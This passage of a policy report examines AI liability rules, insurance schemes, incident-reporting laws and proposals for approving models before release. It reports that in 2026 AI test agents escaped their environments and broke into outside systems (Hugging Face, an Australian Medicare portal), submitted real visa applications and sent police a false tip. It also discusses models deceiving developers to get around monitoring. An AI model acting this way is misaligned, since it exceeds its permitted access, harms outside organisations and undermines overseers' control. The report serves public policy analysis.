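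Tran also asks why taxpayers should help cover losses caused by private AI companies. Governments do this for vaccines and nuclear power partly because they expect a public benefit, and it is less clear that every AI product provides one.

A final objection is that existing law is enough. Anthropic's copyright settlement shows that an AI developer can owe a large sum without a special AI liability law. Kierans and colleagues add that American courts can find a company negligent even when it followed common practice. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lacking a working radio receiver, although many tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A court could likewise compare the cost of an AI safeguard with the harm it would have prevented. To decide what was reasonable, it could use voluntary standards such as the AI Risk Management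 Framework from NIST, the American standards agency.

This gives existing law more force than some advocates of new rules acknowledge, at least when victims can identify the developer and the developer can pay. Copyright owners could point to their own works, but the victim of an anonymous attack might not know which model the attacker used. Courts would also struggle to decide what care was reasonable for a danger that even the developer did not understand. Kierans and colleagues suggest supplementing lawsuits with a federal body that certifies developers' safety practices. In return for taking part, developers would get a liability cap modelled on the Price-Anderson Act.

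## Liability and insurance proposals for AI

Kierans and colleagues would cap the liability of certified AI developers. The Trump administration would rely on lawsuits under existing law, while a bill in Illinois would have excused developers from paying for most catastrophes. Other proposals would make developers strictly liable, require them to buy insurance, or charge them in advance for disasters whose damages nobody could pay afterward.

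### The administration's reliance on lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make AI companies liable for what they build (Wright 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. Bessent later refused to give the companies a "liability shield" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had prompted the argument with a narrower request. He wanted a waiver from competition law so that developers could discuss safety together, which would not have excused Anthropic from paying for an accident.

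Some evidence suggests that liability makes firms more careful. Plants polluted more after the Supreme Court reduced what their parent companies could lose, and BP's investors reacted most strongly once officials said that BP would pay. In both cases, however, people knew which company the law would hold responsible.

When an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, causes harm, existing law may not hold anyone liable. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out a rival's prices, and the agent breaks into the rival's network to get them. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, but the company only asked for prices, the developer had never heard of the rival, and nobody can put the agent on trial. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who warns that an agent could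 do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

The gap is probably smaller in civil law. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told senators that state tort law, the ordinary law of compensation for harm, is flexible enough to apply to AI (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). But according to Eastland (*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026), few precedents show how careful a developer has to be or how a court should divide the blame between developer and user.

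That uncertainty weakens deterrence even for a rich company. By the earlier formula, a developer with $1.75 trillion to lose would spend 59 percent of the best amount on preventing a $5 trillion catastrophe. If it thought a court would hold it liable only one time in four, it would spend about 30 percent.

The administration has not been consistent either. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework, apparently the one the White House published in March 2026, which says that developers should not be responsible when third parties misuse their tools and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability. Under that framework, if a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital could claim only against the criminal, whereas Bessent's principle would make the developer pay.

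Japan's experience shows that liability does not guarantee adequate precautions. Tokyo Electric's unlimited liability did not make it prepare for a larger tsunami, though weak regulation was also to blame. Unlike some American utilities in the 1950s, AI developers have not been held back by a shortage of insurance.

### Bills to settle who is liable

Two proposals in Congress would make the developer's responsibility clearer. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

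A US senator is promoting a bill on liability for AI agents, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. The rule for developers is close to a negligence rule.

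Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7. It would hold developers strictly liable for harm their AI agents cause, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the bill as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue.

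If an AI agent did $300 million of damage to a bank because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found, the developer would owe the bank $300 million under Trahan's draft and nothing under the senators' bill. If the developer had skipped an obvious safeguard, it would be liable under both, but under the senators' bill the bank would have to show what precautions were reasonable, which is difficult when developers themselves do not know which ones work. Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, and the theory supports this where courts can't identify due care.

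Hawley argues that an agent is a product, so a company that makes it recklessly should pay if it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank. Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences. The threat of prison can deter people at a company that has too little money to fear a lawsuit, which no form of damages can do. It could also make engineers less willing to write down their doubts. Aviation gets thousands of reports a month partly because the FAA promises not to punish people for honest mistakes, and a criminal penalty for what a developer "should have known" would discourage such openness.

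The senators' standard could also expose companies that publish their models' weights to heavy liability, since a capable model can probably be used for hacking and its developer can't supervise the copies. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defenders. The companies were not commenting on this bill, but heavy liability could have much the same effect as a ban.

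Neither proposal is likely to pass easily. Most of the other Republicans at Hawley's September 30 hearing stressed the need to keep up with China, and Hawley's position conflicts with the president's. Trahan's text was still a discussion draft in October and had not been formally introduced.

Liability under either standard would also do little about a company with $20 million that adapts a powerful model. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and would not let them argue that the model had acted on its own. Victims would have a clear claim, but catastrophic accidents are also the ones in which the developer is least likely to have enough money to pay.

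### A nuclear-style bargain

Trout, whose argument about over-optimistic developers came up earlier, deals with the shortage of money by copying most of the nuclear scheme. The proposal covers *Critical AI Occurrences*, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or the involvement of particular weapons or critical infrastructure. For such events the developer would face liability that is:

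- strict, so that the developer gives up most defences, though it could still argue that victims had caused the harm or failed to limit their losses;
- exclusive, so that victims claim from the developer and not from the businesses that use its model;
- limited, with a cap set well above what the developer could pay from its own assets.

The developer would also have to buy insurance. Trout places liability on developers because research generally finds that they can prevent harm most cheaply, and that users can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous. Exclusive liability would keep several companies from insuring against the same accident, which would leave insurers with more capacity for the developer's policy.

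The Texas bonding rule, which made small drillers more careful, is the best evidence for making insurance compulsory. But guarantors could learn what careless drilling costs from hundreds of thousands of wells, and no insurer has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. Trout expects insurers to make up for this by modelling how a disaster might happen, inspecting developers, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. Competing insurers would rarely pay for research that also helps their rivals, but Trout argues that they would have to pool their capacity to cover such large losses, as nuclear insurers do through American Nuclear Insurers, and pooling would remove this problem.

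The nuclear record supports part of this. NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to INPO, through which operators inspect each other. Trout cites a case from Rees's history in which a utility ignored INPO's warnings. INPO then shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs. But operators set up INPO only after Three Mile Island, and the NRC had the power to close a plant. Trout does not claim that insurers could fully replace a regulator.

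The amount of cover needed is a harder problem. Trout suggests that raising a cap far above $200 billion would make developers less active but no more careful. After nearly seventy years of experience, private insurers will sell a nuclear site $500 million of cover, which is 0.25% of that amount. If they offered the same to an AI developer, almost all of the remaining $199.5 billion would have to come from other developers or the government.

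Trout defended the cap in 2024 on the ground that bankruptcy would limit liability anyway. This holds for a company worth $20 billion, but not for one worth far more than $200 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion when its shares began trading, so a $200 billion cap would protect money that victims could otherwise claim, while a cap above its assets would be impossible to insure. By the earlier formula, a developer that could lose only $200 billion in a $1 trillion catastrophe would spend about 45 percent of the optimal amount on care, while one that had to pay for all the damage would spend the full amount.

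A developer would lose more than the capped sum. If customers left and investors wrote off half the company's value, its owners would lose over $1 trillion in all, and the cap would make little difference. But BP's shares fell largely because investors expected it to pay, so a company with capped liability might lose less. A better version of Trout's rule for the richest developers might require them to buy whatever insurance is available and leave them liable for any damages it doesn't cover.

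Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI makes a more modest case for compulsory insurance, calling it "a decent step" because it would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are (quoted in PPC Land, 2026). Even a $500 million policy would give an outside company a financial reason to inspect. It would also pay the victims of smaller accidents quickly, which is what nuclear insurance has done best.

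### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Some losses are too large for any private insurer to cover. Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. Trout points to American schemes for terrorism and nuclear power as precedents. Governments usually end up in this role anyway, as they did after Fukushima and the September 11 attacks, but they can decide beforehand whether to charge for the risk.

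Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is

1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year.

If the government charged the developer $100 million a year and halved the charge when the developer halved the risk, the developer would have a reason to spend up to $50 million a year on halving it. This incentive would exist even for a disaster that left nobody to compensate, because the developer would pay before it happened. A flat fee would raise money without rewarding care, and free cover would subsidize developers as the Price-Anderson Act subsidized nuclear operators in 1957. Weil told Politico that covering the largest AI risks without the kind of regulation nuclear plants face "would be like giving up on policy" for reducing them. This is a strong objection to free cover, but it is weaker against a fee that depends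 on the risk, since such a fee would itself encourage developers to reduce it.

Officials could not check the figure of 1 in 10,000 against any record of past accidents. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the fee should be $1 billion a year.

Weil's own proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would have courts do the charging. When a developer causes an accident small enough to compensate, it would also pay punitive damages for the risk it had taken of causing one that nobody could compensate. If *c* is the yearly chance of the catastrophe, *L* the loss and *s* the yearly chance of the smaller accident, the extra damages for each smaller accident should be

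*D* = *cL*/*s*.

If the catastrophe is the same and a smaller accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, *D* is $100 million divided by 1/100, or $10 billion. The developer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century, which averages $100 million a year.

| Yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss | Yearly chance of a smaller accident | Extra damages for each smaller accident |
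|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion |

Anthropic could quickly pay out at most about $212 billion, which is enough for the first three awards, though the third would take nearly half of it. The fourth would be several times that amount. A developer with $2 billion could pay only a fifth of the $10 billion award, so its expected penalty would be $20 million a year instead of $100 million. The proposal therefore suits rich developers and fairly frequent accidents. For poorer developers, it would need compulsory insurance that also covered punitive damages.

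A court would also have to estimate the risk for each developer. If every smaller accident cost a fixed $10 billion, a developer could halve its bill by preventing half of the smaller accidents while leaving the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. The formula avoids this by doubling *D* when *s* halves, but only if the court notices the change. The court would, in effect, have to estimate how likely this particular accident was to have become a catastrophe. The NRC makes the same estimate for events at reactors using a detailed model of each plant, but nobody has such a model for AI.

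American courts might also refuse to award punitive damages this large. In the *Exxon Valdez* case, the Supreme Court allowed punitive damages no larger than the compensation for victims' losses. If a court applied that ratio to an AI accident that did $200 million of damage, it would allow at most $200 million in punitive damages, not $10 billion. The Exxon ruling concerned maritime law, so it would not settle the matter, but Congress or a state legislature would probably have to authorise awards as large as Weil proposes.

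Finally, some of the most useful warnings come from events that harm no one. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, for example, harmed no neighbours, so none could sue. A regulator could charge the operator for such an event, whereas a court under Weil's proposal could act only after an accident had hurt someone.

### The Illinois liability shield

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have reduced developers' liability. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed it in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it. It covers "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

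A developer would owe nothing for such harm if it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents, a safety protocol and a report on each new model. The bill's text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, shows how little this resembles the nuclear bargain:

| | American nuclear operators | Developers under SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Shared payments of up to $16.3 billion, with most defences waived after a severe release | None, unless the developer was reckless or acted on purpose |
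| Money arranged beforehand | Private insurance and premiums owed after an accident | None |
| Safety standard | The NRC's rules | A protocol the developer writes itself |
| Permission to operate | A licence | None |
| Outside checks | Inspections by the NRC and INPO | The protocol explains whether and how the developer uses outside assessors |
| Public information | Event reports to the NRC, but confidential INPO evaluations | Summaries, from which the developer may remove trade secrets and security details |

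Under the bill, a developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The agency would learn things about the models that outsiders often can't, but the bill would give it no power to stop a release.

But these conditions are weak. A developer has to have followed its protocol only before release, so it could neglect its own plans for monitoring the model afterwards and still keep its liability protection. It can also skip publication if it foresees no material difference in capabilities or risk from a model it has already evaluated. Because SB 3444 would remove the protection for breaking a rule the developer wrote itself, it gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. Under the Oil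 Pollution Act, by contrast, a tanker owner loses its liability limit if it breaks a federal safety rule.

The bill's threshold would also let a developer ignore the whole loss once it became large enough, even if the developer could easily pay. If a negligent developer's agent caused $900 million of damage through criminal conduct, victims could sue for all of it, but if the damage came to $1.1 billion, they could recover nothing from the developer.

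OpenAI's representatives argued that the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. A common standard is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't require an exemption from liability. California and New York already required large developers to publish information about their safety measures, so the largest companies would have received the exemption mostly for work they had to do anyway.

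Most outside experts criticized the bill. According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that the law on highly dangerous activities usually ignores the state of mind of whoever caused the harm. It would be very hard to prove that a developer acted intentionally. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, reported that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though the question, as the group described it, did not mention what the companies would do in return.

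Cunningham conceded in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. After three deadline extensions, the bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22 without a floor vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July, Illinois instead enacted a law that requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

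OpenAI endorsed that law too. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said that the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that a member of his team had testified for the bill, since the shield was its central provision.

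## Incident reporting and approval before release for AI

The Illinois audit law also requires developers to report serious incidents, as California already does and New York will from January 2027. The European Union also requires incident reporting, and in October 2026 the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately. None of these governments requires companies to get approval before releasing a model, but several American proposals would.

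### What developers must report

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), developers of the largest models must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A model materially contributes to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. It must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaped human control.
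- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

Deception is therefore the only thing a developer has to report before anyone is harmed. New York's final law uses similar definitions but sets a deadline of 72 hours rather than 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm, and a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025, adds reporting deadlines.

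| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Highest penalty | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four events above | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation | Only deception of the developer |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Nearly the same |
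| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| White House notice, October 2026 | "Incidents", undefined | Immediately | Federal officials are still designing the system | None stated | Not stated |

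AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* is the source for the New York penalties, which were ten times higher in the original bill. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $3 million every 23 minutes, so even New York's highest fine would hardly matter to it. Three percent of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion.

The White House notice followed an incident at Anthropic. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials whom President Trump had put in charge of advanced AI, responded that notification was "not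 optional". But the officials did not explain how they would enforce this or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

The Super Intelligence Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on October 15 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. In December the Justice Department promised to prosecute AI misconduct under existing law but declined to act as a "general regulator" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). For now the notice is closer to a warning than a legal duty.

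### The 2026 intrusions as a test case

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another of its agents breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics.

Outsiders often learned of these events late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the British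 research group GovAI, traces public knowledge of the recent incidents to independent researchers, government testers, and disclosures by the developers and their victims, and compulsory reports played no visible part.

California's law would have required nothing in most or all of these cases. State officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met it. New York's law was not yet in force, and its similar definition would probably have led to the same result.

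European law is less clear. An intrusion that injured nobody and did no serious damage arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. If the guidance is right, a developer that had signed the code would have had five days to tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the largest models. The code would not have required the developer to tell the public.

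OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. The office found the report insufficient and began looking into the incident, according to Fischer and Presta. On December 4, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers tests on unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission could do little about a dangerous test, even though the act would cover the same model once the company sold it.

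The White House notice is broad enough to cover every one of these intrusions, but it came afterwards.

The American state laws could therefore be in force for years yet produce very little information. Suppose developers have 200 intrusions a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming an event that California's definition covers. The industry should then expect one such event every ten years, which is a serious risk, but there is a 90 percent chance that California would receive no report in any given year. The state's Office of Emergency Services must send legislators its first annual summary by January 1, 2027, and they could infer almost nothing about safety from an empty one.

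Reporting deadlines also don't help with slow detection, because they start only when the developer discovers the incident. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened the delay by perhaps a week. To shorten the time before discovery, a regulator would have to require developers to monitor what their models do during tests and keep the records.

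### Near misses and candid reports

Federal agencies moved towards a wider definition on October 16, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and testing. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not the incident affects anyone outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident. The agencies invite developers to report both.

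The visa applications look like a control incident. The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed are harder to classify, because the company had told its models to attack simulated targets and a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. Someone could argue that a person had broken the boundary before the models crossed it. The FAA had a similar problem at Washington, where nobody had agreed on what counted as a close encounter.

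GovAI recommends making near-miss reports compulsory and including events during training and internal use. But a very broad definition of a near miss would make the number of reports hard to manage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have led to harm as a near miss. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with a model and one in 100,000 qualifies, the developer would have to report 1,000 events a day, more than three times as many as NASA's aviation system receives. The NRC assesses events by calculating how close each came to damaging a reactor core, but nobody can yet make a similar calculation for AI. A regulator might start with events that are easy to recognise, such as any unauthorised entry into an outsider's computer or any attempt by a model to switch off its monitoring.

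A candid report can also harm the company that writes it. Hoefer notes that an account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but that alone does not stop a court from using them. GovAI suggests trying out a *safe harbour*, which would legally protect those who report early. The Super Intelligence Force has apparently urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

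Aviation's experience supports some protection for people who report incidents, but the FAA waives penalties only for individual pilots and controllers, and only for honest mistakes. Waiving them for a company worth over $1 trillion creates more moral hazard, because the company also decides how much to spend on preventing mistakes. Protecting individual employees seems safer. California already bars AI developers from punishing staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic danger.

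Reports do little good unless their lessons reach other developers, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse showed in 1977. Neither the states nor the EU requires developers to share what they learn routinely. Leading companies have a private agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) could not establish how much they use it. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious cases. OpenAI allowed one after the Hugging Face intrusion, but its limited scope left important questions unanswered.

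### Proposals for approval before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a control that would apply earlier, modelled on the FAA. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

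Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes applying the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, made by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. A company with $20 million that adapts someone else's model would be exempt, although lawsuits deter small companies least.

Amodei also warned that the most powerful AI systems may, perhaps soon, become less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and may then need stricter rules. The comparison affects when control should begin. An aircraft maker builds and flies prototypes before it gets a type certificate, whereas a reactor's owner needs permission before loading fuel. In November, Amodei moved towards the nuclear approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His new proposals include evaluators inside the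 companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. He still opposes a general pause.

Other proposals differ mainly in who tests the models and who can act on the results. OpenAI published a blueprint in June, the same week that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Both rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal office that evaluates models. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which stockbrokers fund and the government supervises. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) outlines a five-member federal agency. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. *Anthropic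 wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) summarises the bill.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | A federal agency, or private evaluators with government authorisation | The government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluators on a Commerce Department register | A federal judge, at the department's request |
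| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody |
| Great American AI Act | Private auditors with a licence from CAISI | Nobody, unless CAISI's later rules allow it |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself, up to 30 days before release | The body, once its reviews become compulsory |
| Sunstein's commission | Not specified | The commission, by emergency order and perhaps by licence |

### Standards and expertise

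The FAA can reject an aircraft design because it has a numerical standard to compare it with, but no such standard exists for AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of OpenAI's blueprint, finds no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI, though several of the blueprint's main duties depend on such measurements.

Anthropic's draft would let the government stop a model only if the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do at least $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control. As TechSpot describes it, this threshold doesn't include a probability, while the FAA sets a maximum probability for each level of harm. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $900 million loss and another has a 1 in a million chance of causing a $2 billion loss. The expected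 losses are $90 million and $2,000, yet only the second model meets the threshold. California's similar definition requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which would probably exclude the second model but still not cover the first.

The state laws avoid the problem by letting companies set their own standards. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a developer could comply by publishing a statement that it does essentially nothing about these risks. That is an extreme case, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, finds the framework published by Elon Musk's xAI bare and cursory, and sees no realistic way for California to demand a better one. An auditor who checks a company only against its own promises would have the same difficulty. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's law as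 a way to gather evidence before governments commit to detailed rules. That is a reasonable first step if the law produces evidence, but its reporting threshold makes this doubtful.

Regulators could set firmer standards for how companies develop AI than for what their models might do. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development process in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Without estimating any probabilities, an inspector could check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, just as a port inspector can check whether a tanker has a second hull. That check might have prevented the intrusions Anthropic disclosed, but it would not show whether a model was safe to release.

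Testers also need to understand the models, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* observes that most people with that understanding now work for private companies. The Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year, or about $20 million for each of roughly five leading developers. INPO spent about $0.8 million per reactor in 2007, but nuclear technology changed far more slowly than AI does. Khan suggests that with so few developers, a government team might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

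Staffing matters most under OpenAI's blueprint, because a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. A short-staffed agency would therefore approve models by default. The offshore drilling regulator was short of staff before Deepwater Horizon, but a company could not start drilling while its application was still waiting to be read.

### Independence and the power to stop a release

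Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. Shipowners likewise hired the society that certified the *Erika* before it sank. Anthropic's draft also lets developers pay evaluators, provided the payment doesn't affect the evaluators' independence, but that is hard to check. The Great American AI Act has a better safeguard because it would let CAISI revoke a lenient auditor's licence.

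A self-regulatory body depends on industry money too. FINRA limits the conflict of interest by giving public members a majority on its board. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further, funding the standards entirely from outside the industry and having developers pay for shared testing equipment. INPO is a more encouraging precedent, but the NRC backed it, and utilities gained little from each other's secrets. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body.

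Independence from politicians is harder to secure. Sunstein would prefer a commission whose members the president could not dismiss at will, but doubts that the Supreme Court would still allow Congress to create one. The president could publicly promise to remove members only for good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. Japan's nuclear regulator and the American offshore regulator both failed partly because they answered to officials who wanted more production. An AI commission under a president determined to beat China could face similar pressure.

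The American government has already stopped a model without any of these laws. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls the legal authority potentially questionable and notes that Anthropic had no proper way to contest the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to present its evidence to a judge first. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it relies on a judge to understand the evidence and decide quickly. Sunstein's version, an emergency order with court review, would suit a fast-moving danger better.

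The Great American AI Act is weakest on enforcement. CAISI could penalise a developer for not hiring an auditor, but it is unclear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's precautions inadequate. The NTSB is in a similar position when the FAA declines a recommendation, but the FAA can ground aircraft.

The act would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, apparently its successor. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the newer bill's override as narrower, covering only transparency, audits and incident reporting. But the override would not depend on the federal duties remaining in force, so if a court struck down those duties, states still couldn't enforce their own. Khan sees a related danger in OpenAI's blueprint, which would displace the state laws before CAISI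 had the methods to replace them.

### Capture, delay and foreign competition

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all support some form of outside testing, which makes critics suspicious. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that these companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. David Sacks, who prefers liability law to new rules, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". In aviation, federal control of routes protected established airlines from competitors until Congress ended that control but kept the safety rules. An AI regulator could likewise judge whether a model is safe without deciding how many companies may compete.

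Size thresholds protect small companies only until they grow. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it becomes a frontier developer. The company that knows most could also influence a regulator that updates its own standards, so Khan would require the regulator to consult the public and give reasons for each change. These are ordinary duties for American agencies, but they take time.

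Delay is therefore a serious objection. Reactor licence reviews came to take years, and a developer may replace its model within four months. Hassabis's limit of 30 days would take up at most a quarter of those four months, and less if testers started before the developer finished. But a regulator might not be able to keep to 30 days. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents must be reported. A fixed time limit also needs a rule for what happens when it runs out. Automatic approval would favour the developer in the cases where testers are least sure.

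The Trump administration has worried most about losing ground to China. A condition for selling in the United States would partly address this worry because it would also apply to foreign developers, as the FAA's rules apply to foreign aircraft makers. Safety rules can also help an industry grow, as American aviation leaders expected in 1926. A country whose developer caused a catastrophe could lose much of its AI industry.

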